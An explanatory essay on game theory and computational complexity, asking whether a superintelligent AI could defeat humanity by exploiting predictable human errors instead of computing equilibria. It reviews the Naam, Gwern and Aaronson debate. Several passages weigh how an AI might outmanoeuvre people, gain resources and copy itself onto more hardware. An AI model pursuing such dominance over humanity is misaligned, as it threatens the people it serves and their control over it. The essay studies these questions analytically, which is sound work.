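# Winning against people by exploiting their errors instead of computing an equilibrium

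## Best responses, equilibria and the dispute about what winning requires

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own plan. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one. But many questions about equilibria are computationally hard, as the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* recounts, and in large games finding one can be infeasible on any computer.

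Even a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, could not find the equilibrium of an intractable game. Some people infer from this that there is a limit to how thoroughly it could outmanoeuvre humanity. The usual reply is that it could beat people by learning their errors, without solving the game. People in laboratory games tend to reason only a step or two ahead, and they err in predictable ways.

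Whether that reply works depends on the kind of game and on what counts as winning.

### Games, strategies and best responses

Here, a game is anything with players, actions and payoffs, so price wars and border patrols count along with poker. A strategy specifies what a player does, possibly at random, in every situation the game can reach. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the given strategies of the other players. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. It is general-sum when the players' interests may partly overlap, as when an employer and a union would both lose from a strike.

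Matching pennies is about the smallest game that illustrates these ideas. Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins a penny from Ben if the coins match and loses one to him if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Now suppose Ben shows heads 60% of the time. Ann's equilibrium strategy earns her nothing, because a random coin matches Ben's half the time whatever Ben does. Her best response is to show heads in every round. She then wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, for an average profit of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies. (Copying Ben's 60% would be a poor compromise: it earns 0.04.) In general, if Ann shows heads with probability p and Ben with probability q, she earns

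(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

per round. With q at 0.6 the formula rises steadily until p reaches 1. With p at one half it gives zero for every q.

Ann's 60% figure is her opponent model, an estimate of how a particular opponent or a population of opponents will act. Exploitative play means playing an exact or approximate best response to such a model, and it leaves the player open to exploitation in turn. If Ben notices that Ann always shows heads, he switches to tails and takes a penny from her every round. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the value of the game, against an opponent who responds to it perfectly. The value is the average result that each side can secure with best play, which is zero in matching pennies.

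| Ann's strategy | Profit per round if Ben shows heads 60% of the time | Profit per round if Ben responds perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads half the time | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 75% of the time | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Heads always | 0.2 | −1 |

For each extra tenth of a penny Ann hopes to win if her model of Ben is right, she risks losing another half a penny if he has worked out what she is doing.

If Ben keeps playing the same way, small errors in Ann's model of him change her result only slightly. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that if every probability in the model is off by less than ε/(MN), where M is the largest payoff in absolute size and N is the number of actions, the result differs from the predicted one by less than ε. In Ann's case, if Ben's true rate turns out to be 55%, her profit drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

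The larger danger is that Ben may change how he plays. Ganzfried and Sun point out that an opponent may improve, adapt, or have set a trap by playing cautiously at first in order to punish anyone who tries to exploit the caution. Small samples can also mislead. A fair coin tossed a hundred times lands heads sixty or more times in about 3% of cases, so Ann needs roughly a hundred rounds to distinguish Ben's habit clearly from luck, and Ben could change the habit during those rounds.

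### What an equilibrium guarantees, and to whom

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more. The player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent to use it. Algorithms can find such a strategy in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size.

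An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result, but a player who uses it may win no more than that. Ganzfried and Sun imagine an opponent at rock-paper-scissors who has played rock a thousand times in a row. The equilibrium strategy still plays paper only one time in three and breaks even on average.

In other games, the equilibrium player can earn more than the guaranteed minimum without modelling the opponent. Suppose Ben has a third option in matching pennies, which is to hand Ann a penny. He never gains by doing so, and Ann's even mix of heads and tails remains her equilibrium strategy. But if Ben carelessly picks that option in 5% of rounds, Ann collects an average of 0.05 pennies per round from it. Ordinary matching pennies contains no such blunders, since every choice of Ben's does equally well against an even mix, but chess and poker contain many. So the case for modelling an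 opponent is strongest in games where an equilibrium strategy does not already profit from the opponent's mistakes.

With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each show a coin, and whoever differs from the other two pays each of them a penny. It is an equilibrium for all three to choose at random, and another for all three to always show heads. Each player averages zero in both. But if Ann chooses at random while Ben and Cal always show heads, she is the odd one out half the time and pays two pennies, so she loses a penny per round on average. Nobody has made a mistake in any obvious sense, since all three follow equilibrium strategies, but Ann's comes from a different equilibrium than Ben's and Cal's. If Ben and Cal secretly agree on a random face before each round, Ann loses a penny per round on average whatever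 she does.

Overlapping interests cause the same problem with only two players. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A driver who has correctly computed the first equilibrium will still crash in a town where everyone keeps right. Ganzfried and Sun therefore see no compelling theoretical reason to compute one equilibrium and play it repeatedly in games with more than two players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero. The hardness theorems also imply that computing an equilibrium in these games is probably intractable.

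### Finishing ahead, winning by the most, being unbeatable

People who argue about whether an AI could "win" against humanity often have different feats in mind.

A strategy is unbeatable if it has no exploitability. Ann's even mix is unbeatable in this sense, but it gives her no advantage over the Ben who favours heads. In a match of a hundred rounds against him, she finishes ahead about 46% of the time and behind equally often, and the remaining matches are drawn.

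Finishing ahead is a different standard. If Ann always shows heads, she is ahead of Ben after a hundred rounds about 97% of the time. She doesn't need to know that his rate is 60%, only that he leans towards heads, because any such lean makes her very likely to finish ahead in a long enough match.

Winning by as much as possible can require a more detailed model of the opponent. In matching pennies, Ann still needs to know only which way Ben leans, but in a game with many actions, the best response depends on the details of the model, and errors in those details lose money. Maximizing her winnings also means accepting the highest exploitability in the table.

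In general-sum games, a player can finish ahead of her opponent and still score far less than she could have. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose Ann always defects, while Ben cooperates in the first round and then copies Ann's previous move. After a hundred rounds, Ann has beaten Ben by 103 points to 99. If she had always cooperated, they would have tied at 300.

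Most of the dispute about superintelligence concerns doing better than competitors. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that the goal with hard problems in general is often to find a better solution than one's competitors have, rather than the best solution.

### The complexity objection

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, is a well-known proponent of the objection that computation itself will hold AI back. He made the argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published as a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. William Hertling, who also writes science fiction, published an early reply, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014). He compared the question to the Drake equation for extraterrestrial life, a string of probabilities that nobody knows precisely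 enough to multiply.

Naam thinks there will almost certainly be no "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a smarter one faster than the last. His reason is that interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. Chemists cannot exactly solve the equations that govern a molecule with more than a few electrons, and even their fastest approximations require work that grows with the square of the system's size. If designing minds is like that, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. That successor can manage a further 19%, and the gains keep shrinking. The total improvement approaches 2 raised to the power ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which is 2, so the successors never become more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

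*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, reconstructs the general argument roughly as follows. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving slightly larger tasks brings slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Therefore AIs will make little difference in the long run, even if they become the best at everything.

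Neither essay is mainly about strategic contests, but the argument extends easily to them. Dealings between an AI and humanity would be an enormous game with many players and partly shared interests. Equilibria in such games are intractable, so the AI could not compute optimal play, and its strategic dominance would be limited.

I would not grant the "hence" so quickly, a reader might say, and the reader would have a point. A protein folds the same way however badly rival chemists calculate. What Ann needs in order to beat Ben depends on how well Ben plays, and Ben cannot compute the equilibrium either. There is also an awkward mismatch between the theorems and the conclusion. In two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium protects whoever plays it, efficient algorithms find one. In the games where finding one is thought intractable, it would not have protected the AI in the first place.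 (This is only partial comfort. "Efficient" refers to the size of the game written out in full, and nobody could write out Go.)

### The reply from heuristics

Aaronson (2017) gives the shortest statement of the reply in *P ?= NP*, a survey of the open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proof of a yes answer in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, so that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Aaronson remarks that this would limit every digital computer and plausibly human brains too, so it would not distinguish between them. To defeat humanity, robots would need heuristics, or rules of thumb, that were imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave people, rather than a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

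Gwern disputes the premises one at a time. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which few people need. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is a textbook case of intractability, yet by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Gwern answers Naam's own example of protein folding with AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that predicts protein structures without solving the underlying physics exactly. Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, so two agents can face a problem whose difficulty grows equally fast for both, while one runs thousands of times faster or buys more computers. An agent can also swap a hard problem for an easier one that serves the same purpose. Exploitative play does this by computing a best response to Ben instead of an equilibrium,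 although Gwern does not use it as an example.

The most important of these replies for strategy is that small advantages compound. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of about 2882 with the program Komodo at its 2016 rating of 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game, which by Gwern's arithmetic makes it about 99.8% likely to win a five-game match. This is a little loose, because it treats the expected score as a probability of winning, and the score counts a draw as half a win. But the advantage does grow over a match, and Ann's hundred rounds of matching pennies show the same effect with a much smaller edge.

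Aaronson is more careful than some who cite him, and in the same survey he warns against assuming that good-enough solutions are always available. Cryptographers deliberately construct problems on which heuristics fail. For many NP problems, no efficient algorithm can find even a reasonable approximation unless P equals NP. Aaronson also suspects that heuristics seem more successful than they are, because people do not attempt searches they know to be hopeless.

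Ben can defend himself as a cryptographer would, by choosing at random. If he tosses a fair coin, no model of him, however good, gives Ann an advantage. This defence is easy in matching pennies because the game is tiny and everyone knows the right probabilities. In a large game, the intractability that keeps Ann from computing perfect play also keeps Ben from computing the probabilities that would make him safe.

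### Four positions

Four views of what would decide such contests recur in this debate. They don't strictly exclude one another, since someone could reasonably hold one about poker and another about war.

The view that hardness limits dominance is easier to defend in a weaker form than Naam's. An AI that cannot solve a game plays a strategy with weaknesses, possibly large ones that nobody has found. In contests among many parties it has no guarantee at all, as Ann found against Ben and Cal. People can also choose contests, such as encryption, in which clever guessing doesn't help. Aaronson's point that asking for optimal solutions tends to produce hard instances also supports this view. Its importance depends on whether the conflicts that matter would be of that kind. If they mostly reward whoever makes fewer mistakes, hardness doesn't protect one side more than another.

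Others hold that exploiting errors is enough to win. This requires people to make errors that an opponent can predict and profit from, and enough observations to learn them. People must also keep making those errors while they lose. This last requirement seems to me the weakest part of the usual argument, because players may change their style after losing, as card players do after a few bad hands. Ann keeps her profit of 0.2 pennies only until Ben notices what is happening. A model of how people in general play would spare her the hundred rounds of observation, but only if Ben plays like people in general.

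A third view is that approximate equilibrium play, or simply greater skill, wins without a model of the opponent. The chess engine Komodo would beat Carlsen by finding better moves, without studying his habits. Ganzfried and Sun mention a program that played well in three-player limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Its strategy came from an algorithm that converges to equilibrium only in certain games, and no theory explained why it should succeed in this one. On this view, opponent modelling only increases the margin of victory. This view is unconvincing for games like matching pennies, where unexploitable play gains nothing against a weak opponent, and for bargaining, where a player has to anticipate what the other side will accept.

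Finally, some think strategy matters less than resources and luck. Naam observes that corporations already command more intelligence than any individual. He argues that the first AI smarter than a human would still be far less intelligent than the combined minds, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, behind its hardware and software. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a related argument from starting resources. Gwern answers that an AI can gain more resources than it starts with, and that software can copy itself onto as much hardware as is available, which no champion can do.

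The argument from luck is that, past some point, extra intelligence improves prediction little, because looking further ahead means weighing exponentially more possibilities while small measurement errors grow. Kaj Sotala attributes this argument to Anderson and Lawrence in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Weather forecasts become less accurate further ahead for this reason, and forecasts of societies presumably do too. Sotala accepts that there are limits but argues that people need not be anywhere near them. Nobody has measured how far a large society is from its limit, but Ben's distance is known. He would be at the limit if he chose by flipping a fair coin, and his habit of showing heads 60% of the time leaves him 0.2 pennies per round short of it.

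## What is hard to compute: equilibria, best responses and exploitation

Ann's best response to Ben in matching pennies took one line of arithmetic, while no known algorithm can reliably find an equilibrium in a large game with partly shared interests. The argument for exploiting errors depends on this difference in difficulty, which holds as long as Ben never reacts to Ann and the game is small enough to search. When opponents remember, learn or respond to her strategy, theorists have found that some exploitation problems are as hard as computing an equilibrium and others are harder.

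### Why an equilibrium is hard to find

Two n-by-n payoff tables, one for each player, define a two-player game. Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, so the remaining question is how the time needed to find one grows with n.

Theorists classify the difficulty of finding an equilibrium using PPAD, a class that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes it as a class of problems whose solutions must exist because of one specific combinatorial principle. The usual label for hard problems, NP-complete, does not fit because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, as Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

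A maze with one-way doors illustrates the principle. Every room has at most one door in and one door out, and the walker starts in a room with a door out but none in. She can never enter a room twice, because it would need a second door in. The maze is finite, so she must eventually reach a dead end. But if the maze has 2ⁿ rooms and a short program reveals only the neighbours of any room she asks about, the walk may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to find a dead end in any such maze.

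Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in the mid-2000s that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. They allowed an exponentially small error, because some games with three or more players have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no computer can write out in full. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved that the two-player problem is PPAD-complete as well. There had been reason to hope that two-player games would be easier, since they lack the complication of irrational probabilities. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) adds that the first polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games came about half a century after von Neumann's theorem on them, so by analogy one for Nash's games was about due.

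The proofs convert any maze into a game whose equilibrium probabilities simulate, gate by gate, the circuits that describe the maze, as Tim Roughgarden explains in his lectures *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). Anyone who finds an equilibrium of that game can read off a dead end in the maze.

These hardness results assume that PPAD problems are hard, which nobody has proved. PPAD problems could turn out to be easy even if P differs from NP. The evidence that they are hard is that nobody has found a fast algorithm despite decades of attempts.

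### Settling for less

A practical player would accept an approximate equilibrium. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, no player in an ε-approximate equilibrium can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found an algorithm that computes one in n^O(log n/ε²) steps, where n is the number of actions. That is far better than exponential time, but with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, the log n/ε² term in the exponent is already in the hundreds.

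Chen and colleagues proved that the problem stays PPAD-complete if ε has to shrink like any fixed power of 1/n, but left open the case where ε stays constant as the game grows. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, resolved that case under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which is roughly that the maze problem takes nearly exponential time. On that assumption, there is some constant ε > 0 for which every algorithm needs about n^(log n) steps, so the algorithm of Lipton and his co-authors is close to the best possible. The constant may be very small. The problem becomes easy when ε is large enough. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites a polynomial-time algorithm for ε = 1/3 and a later one that improves on it. But at ε = 1/3, a player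 may still be able to gain nearly a third of the whole payoff range by switching strategies.

Equilibria are harder to compute in games with many players. Rubinstein's earlier *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that finding an equilibrium to within constant precision is PPAD-complete for games in which each player has just two actions and interacts with at most three others. For n-player games in general, Rubinstein also proved that any algorithm must look up exponentially many payoffs. That result needs no unproven assumption, but it is less surprising than it sounds because the payoff table is itself exponentially large.

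Other weaker goals are only sometimes easier to compute. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. Algorithms find one in polynomial time when the game is given as an explicit table. But Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, proved that the problem becomes PPAD-complete for polytope games, where a short description can cover exponentially many strategies. A still weaker requirement is that no player choose the worst available reply to the others. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) shows that when players don't randomize, even meeting this requirement is computationally equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium.

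### The zero-sum exception, and what "worst case" means

Linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games efficiently. Ann chooses a number v and a probability for each of her actions, making v as large as possible while keeping her average payoff against each of Ben's actions at least v. The objective and the constraints are linear, and Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

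The method works because Ben wants to minimize Ann's payoff, so when she guards against each of his actions, she also accounts for what he wants. It fails when he has other aims or when there is a third player, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that adding a dummy player who absorbs the others' gains and losses turns any n-player game into a zero-sum game with n + 1 players. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard as general two-player ones.

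PPAD-completeness applies to a whole family of games. If PPAD problems are hard, no algorithm is fast on every game in the family, but a particular game may still be easy. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team showed that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw, although the game has an enormous tree. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta found that random two-player games are also easy on average.

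Chen and colleagues studied what happens when a little random noise is added to every payoff in an arbitrary game. For many problems, such noise destroys the structure that made an instance hard, so an algorithm can solve it quickly. Computing an equilibrium stays hard even with the noise, unless randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem quickly. This suggests that the hard games are not isolated cases. No theorem establishes whether wars or trade negotiations resemble those games or random ones.

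### One backward pass

Computing a best response is easier than computing an equilibrium because the opponent's strategy is fixed and known. Ann can treat Ben's moves as chance events with known probabilities, which leaves her with a single-player decision problem.

In a game given as a table with n actions for each player, Ann computes the average payoff of each of her actions against Ben's probabilities and picks the highest, which takes about n² multiplications. In a game with several moves, she works backwards from the end. A miniature poker game shows how she handles hidden cards. Ann and Ben each put a penny in the pot, and Ben alone draws a card, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. He can give up, which leaves the pot to Ann, or bet another penny. If he bets, Ann can fold and lose her penny, or call and win two pennies against a weak card but lose two against a strong one.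 Ben always bets with a strong card and bluffs with 60% of his weak ones.

Ann starts from the last decision, which is hers. She cannot see Ben's card, but she knows that he holds a strong card and bets in 0.5 of all deals, and bluffs in 0.3. Calling contributes 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4 to her average result, and folding contributes −0.8, so she should call. In the remaining 0.2 of deals Ben gives up and she wins a penny. Her best response therefore loses 0.2 pennies per deal. The equilibrium strategy, which calls two bets in three, loses a third of a penny per deal however often Ben bluffs.

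The calculation visits each position once, so the time it takes is proportional to the size of the tree. It works whether or not the players' interests conflict, and with any number of players, as long as Ann knows all the others' strategies.

The game tree may be too big to search in full. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) gives a count of about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points for no-limit Texas hold'em. Knowing the opponent's strategy helps somewhat. If Ann and Ben each have 40 turns with 30 options per turn, there are about 10¹¹⁸ possible lines of play. If Ann knows exactly how Ben will answer every move, only her own choices multiply, which leaves about 10⁵⁹, still far too many for an exhaustive search. In games of this size, Ann has to approximate her best response, just as she would have to approximate an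 equilibrium, usually by searching part of the tree or solving a simplified version of the game.

### Opponents with a memory

The same difficulty arises in small games once players repeat them, because the tree of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Ann therefore needs a compact description of Ben, such as a finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and the other player's action determines its next state. The Ben who copied Ann's previous move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an automaton with two states. Ann can keep track of his state instead of the whole history and work backwards from round 100. She finds that she should cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns her 301 points, one more than cooperating in every round.

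Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that an algorithm can find a best response to known automata in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is NP-hard if the number of players is part of the input. Thirty opponents with two states each have more than a billion joint states, and Ann's choices affect which of them come next. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed in 1990 that uncertainty can make the problem hard even with one opponent. If Ben has drawn his automaton at random from a known list, no polynomial-time algorithm finds Ann's best response in general unless P equals NP. She has to find out which automaton she is facing while she plays, and a move that would identify one automaton may cause another to punish her for the rest of the game.

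John Nachbar and William Zame (1996) went further and allowed Ben any strategy that a computer program can carry out. They considered repeated games with discounting, in which later payoffs count for less. For many such games, including the prisoner's dilemma, they proved that Ben can use a program to which no program is a best response. This has limited practical importance because discounting makes distant rounds count for almost nothing. Ann can get as close as she likes to the best possible payoff by searching only the early rounds, provided that she has the time.

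### Opponents who err less when errors cost more

Quantal response, the usual model of noisy human choice, makes Ben's behaviour depend on Ann's. In its most common form, he chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is what the action earns him on average and λ measures his rationality. At λ = 0 he chooses every action with equal probability. If one of two actions earns a penny more than the other, he picks the better one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% of the time at λ = 5.

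Ann can no longer treat Ben as a die, because his odds shift with her strategy. Milec and colleagues distinguish two equilibria she might compute. In a quantal Nash equilibrium, her strategy is a best response to Ben's noisy response to it. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, she commits to the strategy that earns her the most once Ben has responded noisily to it. The two would coincide in a zero-sum game against a perfectly rational opponent, but they differ here. The second can require Ann to sometimes use an action that is worse than another whatever Ben does, because this changes which mistakes he makes.

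Quantal Nash and quantal Stackelberg equilibria are both hard to compute, under different assumptions. Finding a quantal Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player games given as tables. The proof raises λ until Ben is so nearly rational that Ann's answer amounts to an approximate Nash equilibrium, so the hardness comes from an opponent with hardly any errors to exploit. The quantal Stackelberg result is stronger evidence against the idea that exploitation avoids hardness. It covers two-player games with several moves and hidden information, in which players never forget what they have learned. The problem is NP-hard for general-sum games, and for zero-sum games when Ben follows the exponential formula with any λ above zero. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Ann assigns the numbers to groups, Ben tends to choose the group that pays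 her less, and she does best when the sums are equal.

In zero-sum games, exploiting an opponent optimally can be harder than computing an equilibrium, the reverse of the usual order. Ann can compute unbeatable play in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but finding the most profitable play against a noisy opponent is NP-hard.

Heuristics can still be profitable. In a card game with almost 100 million possible histories, a heuristic that Milec and colleagues tested earned 2.41 points above the value of the game against a simulated quantal opponent, while approximate equilibrium play earned 1.19. The heuristic was also far more exploitable, at 3.85 points compared with 0.12. But such methods are not guaranteed to gain anything, because for every λ there is a zero-sum game in which the quantal Nash equilibrium earns Ann less than her ordinary equilibrium strategy does.

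### Opponents who learn

Suppose now that Ben learns from experience. His regret is the difference between what he earned and what his best single action would have earned over the same rounds. A no-regret algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, so his average regret per round approaches zero. The standard example is Hedge, or multiplicative weights, which plays each action with probability proportional to e^(ηR), where R is the total the action would have earned so far and η sets the learning speed.

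Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent who knows the game can extract from such a learner. They compared this with the Stackelberg value V, which is what Ann would earn per round if she announced her strategy in advance and Ben gave his best response. V is never lower than her payoff in a Nash equilibrium. They proved that Ann can earn arbitrarily close to V per round in the long run, whichever no-regret algorithm Ben uses, provided that none of his actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mixture of his others).

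If Ben uses a no-regret learning rule in a zero-sum game, Ann cannot win more than the value of the game per round in the long run. One such rule is Hedge, which is very simple and needs no model of Ann. With a well-chosen learning rate, the standard regret bound implies that Ben loses at most about 118 pennies on average over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies. If he instead shows heads 60% of the time, Ann can win about 2,000.

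Outside zero-sum games, an opponent can exploit the same kind of learner. Hedge is mean-based, meaning it hardly ever plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which this hurts the learner. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
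| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. If Ann announces Bottom more than half the time, Ben replies with Middle and she loses 2. Otherwise, no reply gives her a positive average. But she can mislead a learner. She plays Top for the first half of the rounds, so Ben settles on Left, and then she plays Bottom for the rest. Left's total soon falls below zero, and Ben moves to Right, whose total has stayed at zero. Middle would now be his best action, but it did so badly in the first half that its total needs the whole second half to recover. Ann therefore collects 2 points per round for nearly half the game, which averages about 1 per round over the whole game.

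Ben can prevent this by using an algorithm with a stronger property, no swap regret. It ensures that he could not have gained much by switching from one action to another in every round where he played the first, and it limits Ann to V per round. Ann is also limited to V per round if Ben has only two actions.

Ann may be unable to plan such manipulations efficiently, even if she knows how Ben learns. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) assumes that she knows both payoff tables, that Ben uses Hedge, and that she knows his learning rate, η = 1/T^(1−α). Each player has at most T^β actions, and α and β are any constants above 0 and up to 1. The paper proves that, unless P equals NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T can always find a sequence of actions whose total payoff is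 within cT of the best possible. With any such algorithm, Ann therefore falls short by a fixed amount per round in some games, however long she plays. The proof encodes a travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this hardness result to every fixed, deterministic mean-based learner whose threshold for neglecting an action shrinks fast enough as T grows. The problem remains hard even if Ann may randomize in each round while her target is only the best sequence without randomization. In zero-sum games, by contrast, the paper proves that Ann can play a best response to Ben's current probabilities in each round and fall short of the best possible total by no more than Ben's regret bound.

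These are worst-case results about specially constructed general-sum games, and the shortfall they prove may be small. In the newer theorem it is at most 1/48 of the payoff range per round. Ann also has a good fallback. For a game given as payoff tables, linear programming finds the best strategy to announce in polynomial time, and playing it with a slight adjustment earns her nearly V against any no-regret learner, by the theorem of Deng and colleagues. So although getting nearly the maximum out of a learner is intractable, Ann can easily do at least about as well as in any Nash equilibrium, without having to find one. In some settings even the optimum is achievable. Assos and colleagues cite efficient algorithms for games with two actions per player and for learners with a small, bounded memory, and work on auctions in which a seller extracts nearly all the surplus from a mean-based buyer.

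Ann's fallback depends on knowing Ben's payoffs, and discovering them through play can take far too long. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), William Brown, Jon Schneider and Kiran Vodrahalli constructed games and a mean-based learner against which any strategy needs a number of rounds exponential in the size of the game to get close to the Stackelberg value. Each new experiment has to outweigh everything in the learner's memory, so each takes several times as long as the one before. Against learners with no swap regret, the same games take only polynomially many rounds.

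### Two limits on prediction

So far Ann has known either Ben's strategy or the rule that produces it. Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that it can be impossible to learn either one when both players are perfectly rational. In their example, the game is matching pennies with every payoff shifted by a small random amount once, before play begins. Each player knows their own payoffs but not the other's, forecasts the other's behaviour from past moves, and plays a best response to the forecast. Foster and Young proved that in games of this kind, whatever learning rules the players use, forecasts will continue to be substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

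Because of the random shift, a rational player almost always strictly prefers either heads or tails. If Ann could predict Ben's choice, she would respond to it, but if Ben could predict her response, he would choose differently and her prediction would fail. This is a serious obstacle to predicting an equal. It does not protect a player with habits, because the argument holds only if Ben plays a best response to his own forecasts at every step.

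*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) concludes that, under three conditions, a superhuman AI cannot exist. The paper considers finite two-player games in which both players see every move and their interests may overlap. A human, H, and an AI play each game repeatedly and swap roles. One outperforms the other if its expected payoff is strictly higher however many times they repeat the contest. An AI is superhuman if it outperforms H in at least one game and there is no game in which H outperforms it or human experts judge its strategy below average.

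The three conditions are:

- Access: H can read and copy the AI's source code at any point, and so can take its strategy as given.
- Rationality: in every game, H plays a best response to that strategy.
- Freedom of the Mind: the AI may not digitally clone H's brain, and so cannot always predict H's choices.

The proof uses the centipede game. Two players take turns to stop or continue, the total payoff grows with every turn, and stopping just before the other player does is better than letting them stop first. In the only equilibrium where both players would choose optimally at every turn, the first player stops immediately. But people in experiments usually continue for a while and earn more, so in a long enough game, an AI that stopped at once more than 75% of the time would perform below the human average. A superhuman AI must therefore continue at least a quarter of the time. Having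 read the AI's code, H chooses the best moment to stop and finishes ahead, which contradicts the definition of superhuman.

This is exploitation with the roles reversed, since the human wins by reading the AI's strategy and responding to it. Ismail says that if either Access or Freedom of the Mind is dropped, the AI may be superhuman. Rationality is just as demanding, because it requires H to play an exact best response in every game, including those whose trees nobody could search. The result also depends heavily on the definition of superhuman, which disqualifies an AI that trails H in a single kind of game, even if both earn far more there than they would by stopping at once. An AI could fail this definition by losing at centipede to someone who has its source code, and still win every other contest.

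### What has to be measured

Each of these theorems assumes a description of the opponent: an automaton, a value of λ, a learning rule or perfect rationality. Mathematics can establish what follows from the description, but not that people fit it. Ben's 60% rate of showing heads was also an assumption. Experiments are needed to find out how far real players stray from random or optimal choice, and whether they keep doing so once it starts to lower their payoffs.

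## Algorithms that model and exploit an opponent, and their tests on simulated players

An algorithm that exploits an opponent has to learn how the opponent plays during the game, from actions that are partly random. In poker, it may have to do this without ever seeing the opponent's cards. Researchers usually test such algorithms against other programs whose exact strategies they know. They can then calculate how much a perfect response would have won, which nobody can do for a human opponent.

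### From a prior to a response

Ganzfried and Sun describe the general procedure. The algorithm starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every round, it updates those probabilities based on the opponent's actions and plays a response. This can be a best response, or a more cautious one that limits the loss if the estimate is wrong.

A common prior, the Dirichlet distribution, works like a set of imaginary observations. Ann might begin a game of matching pennies as though she had already seen Ben show five heads and five tails. If he then shows 13 heads in 20 rounds, her estimate becomes 18 heads in 30, or 60%. With more imaginary observations, she would react less to chance streaks but take longer to profit from a real habit.

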